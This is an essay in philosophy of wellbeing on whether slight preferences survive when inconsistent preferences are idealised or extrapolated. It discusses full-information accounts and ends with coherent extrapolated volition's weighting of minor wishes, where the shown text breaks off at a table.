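# Whether Small Preferences Survive Extrapolation When Preferences Are Inconsistent

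## What it means for a preference to be small, inconsistent or extrapolated

Idealised-preference accounts in ethics tie what is good for a person to what that person would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. These views start from people's actual preferences, which are often inconsistent, so some have to be given up. The question is whether the small ones are given up, and whether they should be.

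Suppose Ruth is choosing between three flats, one overlooking the river, one facing a courtyard and one beside the station. She strongly prefers the river flat to the courtyard flat, because the courtyard flat is dark. She strongly prefers the courtyard flat to the station flat, because trains run past the station until one in the morning. The station and river flats are much alike, since both are bright and both are loud (the river flat is on a main road). Between those two, she slightly prefers the station flat because it has a better kitchen. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, with river over courtyard, courtyard over station, and station over river.

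She can make her preferences consistent by giving up any one of the three. If she drops her slight preference for the station flat over the river flat, the ranking is river, courtyard, station. This keeps both strong preferences, but it puts the river flat far above the station flat, even though she can hardly choose between them. If she instead decides that noise bothers her less than she thought, the ranking is station, river, courtyard. If she decides that quiet matters more than light, it is courtyard, station, river. Both of these last two rankings keep the slight preference.

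### Preferences, cycles and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. "Ruth prefers the river flat to the courtyard flat" states a preference in this sense, but "Ruth likes the river flat" does not. A person who finds two options equally good is indifferent between them, which is different from having no view.

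A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Most people's preferences are not complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Plenty of people could not say which they prefer, but would not say they are indifferent either. Sometimes such a gap comes from ignorance or lack of reflection, and then there may be exactly one way the person would close it. Sometimes she could close it in several ways, and nothing about her determines which. Sometimes the two options have merits that she cannot compare at all. More knowledge should help with ignorance, but it is much less clear that it helps in the other cases.

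*Transitivity* is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Ruth violates it because her preferences form a *cycle*, a set of preferences that returns to its start. She has a view on every pair of flats, but those views don't add up to a ranking. Her case is worse than mere incompleteness, which is having no view on some pairs. Many philosophers think that rationality permits such gaps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), but most decision theorists add that it should be possible to fill them without breaking transitivity. Ruth has no gaps to fill, so she would have to change at least one of her preferences to satisfy transitivity.

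Her cycle arises because she focuses on a different feature in each comparison. The decision theory entry gives a similar example with cars, where speed decides one comparison, safety another and beauty the third. Larry Temkin sees no reason why transitivity should hold for preferences like these. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what an option is like for the person, a full description should include that change, and if it doesn't, the option's desirability should not change. On Broome's view, some apparent cycles therefore result only from describing the options carelessly.

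Having cyclic preferences is also different from being torn between desires. A dieter who wants the cake and wants to lose weight cannot satisfy both desires. If on the whole she would rather skip the cake, her preferences are consistent, even though she gives up something she wants. The usual terms are *partial* preferences, which concern one aspect of the options, and *total* preferences, which take everything into account. Ruth's partial preferences for light and for quiet conflict whenever she compares the courtyard flat with either of the others. She could still have ranked the flats consistently, for example as station, river, courtyard, even though that puts the only quiet flat last. The inconsistency at issue here is in total preferences.

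But conflict between partial preferences can produce a cycle. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for deriving total preferences from partial ones satisfies four seemingly plausible conditions and also yields a complete and transitive ranking. So a person might rank flats consistently by light, by quiet and by rent, and still prefer flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A overall.

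A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, one exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive, so Ruth has none. When one exists, the numbers may show only the order of the options. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as scores of 900, 2 and 1.

To get at *strength*, meaning how much someone prefers one option to another, decision theorists use lotteries. Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Suppose that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Put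 Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must sit at

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34.$$

Her preference for Bangkok over Amsterdam is then three times as strong as her preference for Cardiff over Bangkok. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and the gaps are 3 and 1, the same ratio.

A preference is therefore slight only by comparison with the same person's other preferences. The scale has no absolute unit, and without further assumptions it can't be used to compare the strength of Ruth's preferences with her neighbour's. The method also assumes that a person's preferences already form a ranking. Ruth's do not, so no single scale of this kind covers her three flats. If we call two of her preferences strong and one slight, we must be using a cruder measure, perhaps how keenly she feels about each pair with the two flats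 in front of her, or how much extra rent she would pay for the one she prefers. Any rule for keeping strong preferences and dropping weak ones needs a measure of strength, and the best measure available works properly only when the preferences are already consistent.

### Slight preferences and local preferences

A preference can be small because it is weak or because it concerns very little. Suppose a man cares fiercely that someone reads his grandmother's poem aloud at the New Year's dinner, but gives the poem no thought on any other evening. His preference is *local* because it concerns a narrow range of circumstances, but it isn't *slight* at all. The same man faintly prefers warm plates to cold ones at every meal. This preference is slight, since he would never bother to mention a cold plate, but it applies to about a thousand meals a year.

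A procedure that ignores weak preferences drops his wish for warm plates and keeps his wish about the poem, while one that ignores narrow preferences may do the reverse. Derek Parfit's "global" desire theory, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) summarises, selects desires by something close to scope. It counts a desire only if the desire is about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. The theory is motivated by a case of addiction. Becoming addicted to a drug would let a person fulfil many more desires than staying clean, yet it does not seem to make the person's life go better. Counting only global desires gives the right answer, since the person wants not to have an addicted life. But the test ignores strength. Applied strictly, it would seem to exclude the wish about the poem, however strong, because that wish is about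 one evening. It would seem to exclude the wish for warm plates too, because that wish is about each meal rather than about a life, even though it recurs at every meal.

Scope depends partly on how one counts. "Warm plates at every meal" can be listed as one wide preference or a thousand narrow ones, and a procedure that adds up preferences might treat the same man differently depending on how someone wrote the list. Scope also affects how often a preference can conflict with others. The wish for warm plates can conflict with haste, or with the cost of running the oven, on any day of the year, while the wish about the poem can conflict only with other wishes about that one dinner.

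### What counts as surviving

Suppose someone works out a single consistent ranking from Ruth's three preferences. Her slight preference for the station flat over the river flat could survive in three senses. The station flat could still rank above the river flat, the preference could at least have affected how the options scored, or Ruth could end up with the station flat rather than the river flat.

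A preference can keep its weight and still fail on both other counts. We can give Ruth's strong preferences a rough weight of 10 each and her slight one a weight of 1, then score each flat by adding the preferences in its favour and subtracting those against it. This rule is crude, and others are possible, but it is enough to illustrate the point.

| Flat | From the two strong preferences | From the slight preference | Total |
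|---|---|---|---|
| River | +10 | −1 | 9 |
| Courtyard | −10 + 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Station | −10 | +1 | −9 |

Ruth's slight preference for the station over the river counts in full, reducing the river's lead over the station from 20 points to 18. But the final ranking is still river, courtyard, station, which reverses that preference, and Ruth moves in by the river.

Keeping her slight preference for the station flat over the river flat does not guarantee that she gets the station flat, either. If she ranks the flats courtyard, station, river, she keeps that preference but lives in the courtyard flat. She can also end up in the station flat when she ranks it last, if the landlord lets the other two to someone else.

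A claim that a procedure "takes account of" every preference usually means that each preference is given some weight. This could be true even if slight preferences are nearly always outweighed. Their weight still matters, because a slight preference decides the outcome when everything else is equal.

A small preference that conflicts with no others ought to be safe. Ruth slightly prefers a blue front door to a green one, and none of her other preferences bears on the colour of doors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple way to combine partial preferences that never disagree, which is to rank one option above another if any one aspect favours it. Under that rule, even the faintest preference decides how its two options are ranked. However, checking for conflicts one preference at a time is not enough, because Ruth's preference for station over river is compatible with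 each of her two strong preferences alone and conflicts only with the two together.

The blue door has one remaining danger, which is that a procedure discards the preference as noise. Some representations of preference contain a *just noticeable difference*, a threshold δ such that the person prefers A to B only if

$$u(A) - u(B) > \delta.$$

The formula is unobjectionable as a description of what people can discern. But if someone used it to clean up a person's preferences and set δ a little too high, they would delete the preference for the blue door even though nothing outweighed it.

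Statistical models handle small preferences more gently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wanted to assign utilities to the answers that language models give when asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, and those answers are not always transitive. They used a random utility model, in which the value of each option varies around an average μ with some spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

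$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s, the combined spread of the two options, is the square root of the sum of their squared spreads. If Ruth picked the blue door 55 times in 100, a model of this type could record a gap between the averages of about an eighth of s. The gap is tiny, but the order survives. In a cycle the model has no such room. The averages are ordinary numbers and stand in some order, so at least one of the preferences in the circle has to go down as fluctuation, even if the person meant it.

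Ignoring small differences can even create a cycle. In an example that George Schumm published in 1987, a person compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with one red, one green and one blue ball. She notices only that box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. To illustrate with numbers that are not Schumm's, suppose the red balls in boxes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 2, 0 and 1 to her, the green balls 1, 2 and 0, and the blue balls 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that she can notice a gap of 2 but not a gap of 1. These values produce the preferences described. Each box is worth 3 in total, so the cycle exists only because she misses the gaps of 1. If she noticed them, she would be indifferent between the boxes.

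### Wanting under better conditions

On an idealised-preference account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want under improved conditions. In Richard Arneson's version, she would deliberate thoroughly with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. In Peter Railton's version, a fully informed counterpart of the person acts as her adviser. Such accounts are attractive because they need not count wishes that rest on mistakes, but a standing objection is that there is no easy way to work out what a given person's ideal preferences would be.

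*Extrapolation* is the attempt to work out, from the preferences a person has now, what they would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade, because your friend would want that if he knew what you know. The theory extends this to what people would want if they had heard more arguments and understood themselves better, and it defines what is right as what they would then want. Coherent extrapolated volition is the corresponding proposal that an AI should act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where those wishes agree.

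Extrapolation can remove a preference without another preference overriding it. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Once Fred knows this, he no longer prefers box A, and he has lost nothing he cared about. Ruth's slight preference might disappear in the same way. If she prefers the station flat only because she believes its kitchen is new, and the kitchen turns out to be thirty years old, her preferences stop being circular once she finds out. The case is harder if she has seen all three flats, knows everything about them, and still slightly prefers the station flat.

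## Small preferences when a person is imagined fully informed

When people learn more, they often end up wanting something else, and they are usually glad of the change. Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and that his wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would fade if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. A *full-information account* is an idealised-preference account based on what a person would want if she knew all such facts. In Loeb's examples, the new facts correct a mistake. Many slight preferences rest on no mistake, and it is much less clear how more knowledge should affect them.

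### Brandt's test and Railton's formula

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available facts relevant to a desire, at the moments when they matter and without praise or scolding from anyone. Brandt calls the desire rational if it would survive this process, and he explains a person's good in terms of rational desires.

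Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and Brandt's test may well remove this aversion. If so, the new job is better for him, however strongly he feels about Harvard. The test depends on whether the facts would remove a desire, so a strong preference can fail it while a faint liking for marmalade passes.

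Peter Railton adds a step in his article "Facts and Values" (1986). A person's good is "what he would want himself to want", or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He must also be "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Such a lapse is a failure to take the means to one's own ends. Unlike Railton, Brandt requires only the information available. Loeb thinks this restriction is a mistake, since what is good for someone would then vary with the science of his day.

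Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, illustrates the idea with Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk, which would not help him. The fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, which would help. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make this good advice, and that these facts hold whatever Lonnie thinks about them.

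### An informed self with better taste

Dennis drinks instant coffee, which he likes slightly more than the filter coffee at work, but not enough to climb a flight of stairs for it. His fully informed self has trained his palate by tasting every coffee there is, so he finds instant coffee thin and slightly burnt.

On the *exemplar* version of the account, whatever Dennis's informed self would want for himself is good for Dennis. Informed Dennis wants filter coffee, so filter coffee is good for Dennis. The opposite preference has replaced his original slight one. This version also has trouble outside matters of taste. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that it may be good for someone to look up when a film starts, although his fully informed self, who already knows when it starts, would not want to.

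On Railton's *advice* version, what matters is what informed Dennis would want for Dennis as he actually is. Informed Dennis knows that Dennis can't taste what he is missing and gets a little more pleasure from the instant coffee. He can therefore recommend the instant coffee to Dennis even if he would choose something else for himself. Fumagalli (2025) writes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even leading critics of such accounts regard the move to advice as an improvement.

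The advice version can keep the preference, but it won't always. Suppose informed Dennis cares only about how much Dennis enjoys each cup, and the invented figures are as follows.

| | Instant coffee | Filter coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis's present palate | 4 | 3 |
| A trained palate | 1 | 7 |

If Dennis's palate stays as it is, instant coffee is better by one point. But informed Dennis could also advise him to train his palate. Raising his enjoyment from 4 to 7 a cup might well be worth some weeks of tedious tasting. Railton's wording makes this advice hard to exclude, because his formula concerns what Dennis would want himself to *want*, and training his palate is one way to come to want better coffee. The slight preference for instant coffee is sure to survive only if informed Dennis has to take the actual Dennis's tastes as given, and it is unclear whether contemplating "his present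 situation" requires that.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a limit on advice from a fully informed self. My informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. So I must be able to acquire the new desire rationally, and this depends on what my informed self could reliably convey to me. Informed Dennis cannot convey the taste of a great coffee to someone who can't yet taste it. At most he could forecast that Dennis will eventually like it, and Dennis would need a reason to believe him. Shemmer's limit therefore gives present tastes some protection, though not much against an adviser whose forecasts have usually been right.

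Zhuang raises a related difficulty with a man called David, who is miserable in a foreign city and does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose that listening to music would be good for him for its own sake. If his informed self recommends the festival because David already loves music, then what is good for David depends on his present state of mind, and Zhuang thinks this undermines Railton's claim that such facts are independent of the subject. If the recommendation rests on a love of music that only informed David has, it is unclear why it should move the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears a violin. (If nobody can tell what informed David would recommend, Zhuang thinks the account may go in a circle.)

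Railton can probably accept basing the advice on present tastes. Dennis could be wrong about whether he enjoys instant coffee, so the fact that he enjoys it is independent of his opinions, though not of his mind. An advice version based on present tastes keeps slight, harmless ones. If the advice instead depends on the informed self's own tastes, the theory is really the exemplar version, even if it is presented as an advice version.

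Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, worried that an informed self, used to a far better life, might judge the actual person better off dead, much as we might recoil from the thought of living with severe brain damage. The same distortion could affect small preferences. An informed self who has come to despise instant coffee may find it hard to want it for anyone, even Dennis, who enjoys it.

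### How vivid facts can remove a harmless taste

Suppose a woman likes honey on her toast slightly more than jam. She knows that bees make honey by repeatedly regurgitating nectar, and it doesn't bother her. To apply Brandt's test to her preference, she pictures the process in close-up each morning as she reaches for the jar. After two weeks, she no longer likes honey.

Brandt counted information as relevant if having it in mind would affect how attractive an option seems. By that standard, anything sufficiently disgusting is relevant. The digestive habits of bees would therefore be relevant to a person's preference for honey at breakfast, even if she already knew about them and honey tastes the same as before.

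Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that dwelling vividly on a fact can change what a person wants without showing that the original want was mistaken. The change may depend on squeamishness or on what the person happens to find absorbing, and neither has much to do with what it makes sense to want.

Slight preferences are especially easy to reverse in this way. If honey leads jam by 1 point and the disgust lowers honey's score by 2, she comes to prefer jam, whereas with a 10-point lead she would still prefer honey. Brandt's test does not directly take the strength of a desire into account, but a smaller loss is enough to reverse a weak desire.

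A defender of Brandt could insist that all the facts be equally vivid. The woman would also have to picture the vat in which the jam was boiled and how good the honey tastes, and keep picturing these things until the disgust wore off, as it does for medical students. This might well restore her preference, but whether it does still depends on accidents of her psychology, which was the original objection. The advice version handles the case better, since her informed self may be too disgusted to eat honey and still see that her actual self, who never thinks about bees at breakfast, should have it.

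### Why idealise wants at all?

If learning facts can change what people want in irrelevant ways, why should anyone defer to informed wants? David Enoch asks a sharper version of this question in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He directs it at *subjectivists*, who think that things are good for us because we want them, and therefore deny that our wants are attempts to detect value that was already there.

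Enoch compares wants to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch *made* it four o'clock by reading four o'clock, it would be right even with a flat battery. Enoch thinks subjectivists must treat wants like this second watch, so a person's actual wants should settle what is good for them. That gives absurd results, such as that drinking poison can be good for a person. Informed wants give better results, but Enoch argues that subjectivism itself gives no reason to prefer them. Subjectivists appear to have adjusted the theory to fit answers they had already accepted on other grounds.

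Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the informed self can be right or wrong about what the options are like, which is an ordinary fact with no value built into it. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet love it once he tries it. His present indifference is, in a sense, indifference to pineapple as he wrongly imagines it. Sobel grants that people can want things they misunderstand, but he claims that a desire is more genuinely *for* its object if it would persist once the person understood accurately what the object was like. A subjectivist who cares about desires then has a reason to give such desires authority that does not depend on any earlier list of what is good.

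He compares this to a careful ice cream tasting. The testers cleanse each person's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure nobody has just brushed their teeth. They may run the test blind, with no idea which flavour ought to win. The precautions are meant to give people an accurate impression of each flavour, and nobody needs to assume that there is a correct favourite.

Sobel's answer to Enoch seems right for matters like these, and it has a consequence for small preferences that Sobel does not draw. If informing a person means giving him an accurate sense of what an option would be like for *him*, then being informed doesn't require a trained palate. With one, Dennis would learn what instant coffee is like for somebody else. He has drunk it for years and knows exactly what it is like for him, so his mild preference already counts as informed. The honey lover's preference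 does too. Sobel points out that David Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination and Bernard Williams only for freedom from false belief, and neither standard requires the honey lover to think about bees.

Sobel mentions, but sets aside, the possible defence that desires formed with complete and accurate information might be more rational, because reason has then shaped them as fully as it can. This defence would let in far more information, including every fact about honey, however disagreeable, so the woman's preference for it would again be at risk.

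Sobel accepts that his preferred defence supports an idealisation only to the extent that the idealisation can supply an accurate forecast of the options. In 1994 he had argued that nobody could have such a forecast for all the lives open to them.

### One person, many informed selves

Sobel's 1994 paper contains two connected arguments. One concerns time.

1. What a person cares about changes over her life.
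2. Her informed self at thirty may therefore judge her options differently from her informed self at sixty.
3. It would be arbitrary to let one of these informed selves decide.
4. Combining their judgements requires a way to trade the preferences of one against those of another, and the full-information account does not supply it.
5. So where her informed selves disagree, the account does not determine what is good for her.

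One could deny that they would disagree if they had the same facts. But this needs an argument, and Sobel's other objection makes one harder to find.

1. Some lives can be assessed only by someone who has experienced them.
2. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she would have done otherwise.
3. If her informed self lives the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones colour the later ones.
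4. If her informed self forgets each life before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end, she then looks back on each life from a point of view unlike the one from which she lived it.
5. So neither procedure guarantees an accurate comparison.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. After several of them, nobody is in a position to find out what another would have been like as a first. (He also thought that recovering the memories of countless lives might drive the informed self mad.)

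The same thing happens with coffee. To find out whether Dennis would prefer instant to every other kind, his informed self has to try the others, and trying them trains his palate. Cleansing the palate between cups removes the taste of the last coffee but not what he has learned to notice. This may not affect a strong preference, since no number of tastings will make anyone prefer bleach. But a slight preference can easily depend on the order in which he tries the coffees, so informed versions of Dennis are likely to disagree about it.

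crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament as a reply. Somebody simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times of life and developing along different paths, and appoints some of them to vote and trade with each other. No version has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the voting gives a way to combine the voices. Some version of Dennis who never took up tasting could sit in the parliament and speak for instant coffee. He might not hold out for it, though. Delegates who trade give up what matters least to them in return for something that matters more, and a slight preference is the obvious thing to give up.

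This reply has a modest aim, because the two proposed the parliament as a way for an AI system to find out roughly what a person values (their interest was in coherent extrapolated volition). They concede that it may fail as a definition of what is good for her. Reasonable accuracy is enough for finding out what she values, but a definition has to be right in every case.

Other replies also relax the standard. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online analysis of Sobel's paper, Gwern says the paper's key premise is that the judge of lives must never err, and rejects it. Gwern argues that this standard could be used to refute any moral theory, because one can always construct a case in which an agent following the theory goes wrong. Gwern also cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who compares lives in pairs and settles for a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. In another thesis,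 Anton Tupa doubts that the judge must share each life's point of view to assess it flawlessly. Murphy (1999) notes that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's criticism altogether.

Giving up perfection seems reasonable, but the cost falls mostly on slight preferences. Suppose the judge estimates the value of each option with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2, and that the errors are independent. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8. If one option is truly better by *d*, the judge ranks the two correctly with probability

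$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

For *d* = 10, this probability is above 99.9%. For Dennis's coffee, where *d* = 1, it is about 64%, not much better than a coin toss. A defender can fairly answer that a mistake about Dennis's coffee leaves him only one point worse off. That is a reason not to mind losing a slight preference in a single case, but it doesn't make the preference more likely to survive.

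### An adviser who has lost her own standpoint

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, worries instead about what a person would have to become to be fully informed. She observes that we have an ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which someone could take in all her possible lives at once, including how each would look to the person living it. She argues that such a being's judgements would lack authority for us, and that the ideal itself makes no sense.

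Norlin (1995), in a review, summarises the argument about authority, which starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Her informed adviser may need emotional capacities that she lacks in order to understand all her options. For example, suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser can understand how this feels to them only by empathising, and will then care about their discomfort. But if the woman has no empathy, she may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order chocolate pie.

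This argument supports small preferences more than it undermines them. Dennis can treat his informed self's view of coffee the way the chocolate-hater treats the pie. If a recommendation has to connect with what he cares about, even his faint, ordinary likings limit what any adviser can impose on him.

Rosati argues that the ideal of a fully informed person is incoherent because different lives can require different kinds of people to appreciate them. A life of sympathetic attention to others requires sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness suppresses. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference for either.

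Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that whether ordinary people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question. He also notes that both arguments apply only if "full information" means all there is to know about one's options. If it meant everything the person is *capable* of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting account. Rosati also argues that the full-information account identifies people with their current motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals for herself can count among her motivations.

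The argument about coherence doesn't apply to many small preferences. As Norlin says, a person's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice ice cream or peach, so she can compare the two without becoming a different person. The problem arises when a taste is part of a wider sensibility. A man might like his dingy local pub partly because he doesn't tend to notice dinginess. An adviser who notices it no longer has the outlook that made the pub pleasant.

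### Asking for less than full information

Norlin's suggestion is close to Fumagalli's position. Fumagalli distinguishes three theories of welfare, on which a person's welfare consists in satisfying her *actual*, *informed* or *ideal* preferences. Her informed preferences are those she can form with accurate information and considered judgement, and her ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He calls the ideal theory untenable and defends the informed one. He does not try to rebut the criticisms made by Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, because he thinks they apply only to ideal preferences.

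Fumagalli accepts that people have no tidy set of informed preferences waiting to be uncovered, but says that the theory doesn't need one. He argues that information and consistency come in degrees, so satisfying preferences that are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent can still constitute welfare. He also argues that economists can often reconstruct informed preferences reliably from inconsistent choices, at least within limits, because a person who makes a few intransitive choices usually makes many transitive ones that economists can work from.

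The details of how a person's preferences are reconstructed matter a good deal for small preferences. One method that Fumagalli discusses, due to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, ranks one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with circumstances that should not matter, the method does not rank the options unless some of the choices were demonstrable mistakes. Suppose Dennis takes instant coffee on nineteen mornings out of twenty and filter on the other, for no reason he could name. If he misread the label that morning, the economist can discard the choice and rank instant first. If he just felt like filter, the method yields no ranking. Under a random utility model, the same twenty mornings would show a clear preference for instant coffee.

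Fumagalli also describes cases in which people's willingness to pay for something shifts with how the question is framed, but economists can still set upper and lower bounds on it. Suppose that Ruth, choosing among the same three flats, would pay between £120 and £200 a month extra for the river flat over the courtyard flat, depending on who asks and how. Every figure in that range favours the river flat, so her strong preference survives the imprecision. For the station flat over the river flat, suppose her answers run from £10 extra to minus £15. Her slight preference does not survive, because that range includes zero and nobody can tell from it which of the two flats is better for her.

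At least nothing has reversed the small preference. On the exemplar version, a trained palate made filter coffee better for Dennis, but an economist who finds no clear ranking has no grounds for taking the instant coffee away. Slight preferences probably fare no better on any other informed-preference account, though this is little help if somebody has to choose on Ruth's behalf.

Fumagalli's positive argument is somewhat weaker than his defence. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher welfare-relevant payoffs, partly because intransitive preferences can expose them to guaranteed loss. This is persuasive for poison and for preference cycles that someone exploits for money, but it has little bearing on a harmless taste that involves no false belief, where the only apparent payoff is the pleasure of the coffee.

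### Different routes to the same facts

Anyone who insists on full information has to say how the person acquires it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has himself been inclined towards idealising accounts, argues that different ways of idealising the same person may lead to very different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her too. It is unclear whether reading it would count as becoming informed or as brainwashing. The order in which she learns things may also matter, since reading the novel early may change how she interprets everything she learns afterwards and leave her with different values than if she had read it last.

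Enoch's watch example shows why this is hard to settle. If there were an independent truth about her good, she could ask which order of reading was more likely to reveal it. But according to idealising subjectivism, there is no truth about her good until the idealisation produces one. She could choose a procedure by her own standards, but she may be as divided about procedures as about anything else.

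Carlsmith allows that the different procedures may converge. If they don't, he suggests, it may be reasonable to tolerate the indeterminacy, because diverging informed selves can still agree on a lot. Hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, for instance, so doing that would be a mistake for the actual person whichever of them she listened to. Such agreement supports preferences that hold up under almost any history of learning, but it doesn't help Dennis if sixty of his hundred informed selves took up coffee tasting and forty did not.

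Carlsmith also doubts that facts can resolve conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. If she can't work out how to weigh them with imperfect knowledge, she won't be able to with perfect knowledge either. Suppose Ruth knows everything about her three flats, including the noise level on the main road and the age of the station flat's kitchen. Her preferences may still run in a circle. If she has to produce a ranking, which preference she gives up could depend on where she spent her last evening. After a night beside the trains, she might put quiet first, and after a day in the dark courtyard flat, she might decide that she can bear the noise. In either case she would keep her slight preference for the station flat over the river flat. On another day, with the same information, she might drop that preference because she decides the kitchen doesn't matter much.

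## How coherent extrapolated volition weighs minor preferences

Anyone who acts for Ruth needs a rule for when she is fully informed and her preferences are still circular. Yudkowsky offers the beginnings of one in his account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He wanted to describe what a machine should do with the wishes of billions of people, many of them confused, so he included rough quantities that make a wish count for more or less. He calls three of them (spread, muddle and distance) ad hoc, and in 2004 he expected to replace them with something more elegant.

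### Spread, muddle, distance and strength

*Spread* is unpredictability in what a person would want. If you are certain to want a banana tomorrow, or certain not to, there is no spread. If the best available prediction is a 30% chance that you will want one, there is some spread. The cause may be genuine randomness, a fact nobody knows, or a calculation too long to carry out.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you wouldn't want the banana once you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. Better forecasting doesn't help, because your reaction is already known in both cases. Fred, who wants the diamond, is muddled if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

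Ruth's cycle looks much like the banana case. Whichever flat she gets, she would rather have another, though in the river flat her only complaint would be a slightly worse kitchen. Her muddle is mild if it depends on how badly she would complain about the best flat available to her, but as serious as in any other cycle if it depends on whether her preferences contradict each other. Yudkowsky mentions both kinds of trouble in his definition but gives no way to measure either.

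*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

Yudkowsky also counts a wish as stronger if the person backs it with more emotion or a more settled philosophy. It is unclear which wish is stronger when a man is furious about a parking space and calmly convinced that he should give away a tenth of his income. CEV also has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which the lottery method alone does not allow.

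Uncertainty about a major choice can cause spread in slight preferences. Yudkowsky points out that if you are unsure what kind of person to become, this may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. A man who can't decide whether to enter a monastery may have no predictable preference about balconies, even though balconies have never puzzled him. Conversely, someone who is undecided now may have a predictable extrapolated choice. In Yudkowsky's example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

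### Sixty per cent against ten

Yudkowsky wants the system to act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. He calls this agreement coherence and says it is more than a majority vote. He suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might be enough to counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

He gives no formula. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong, unmuddled wish has a weight of 1 per person, a slight wish has a weight of 1/3, and muddle halves the weight of any wish. For every 100 people, the 10% then have a total weight of 10, and the total for the 60% depends on whether their preference is slight, muddled, or both.

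| Preference of the 60% | Their total | Total for the 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and unmuddled | 60 | 10 |
| Strong but muddled | 30 | 10 |
| Slight but unmuddled | 20 | 10 |
| Slight and muddled | 10 | 10 |

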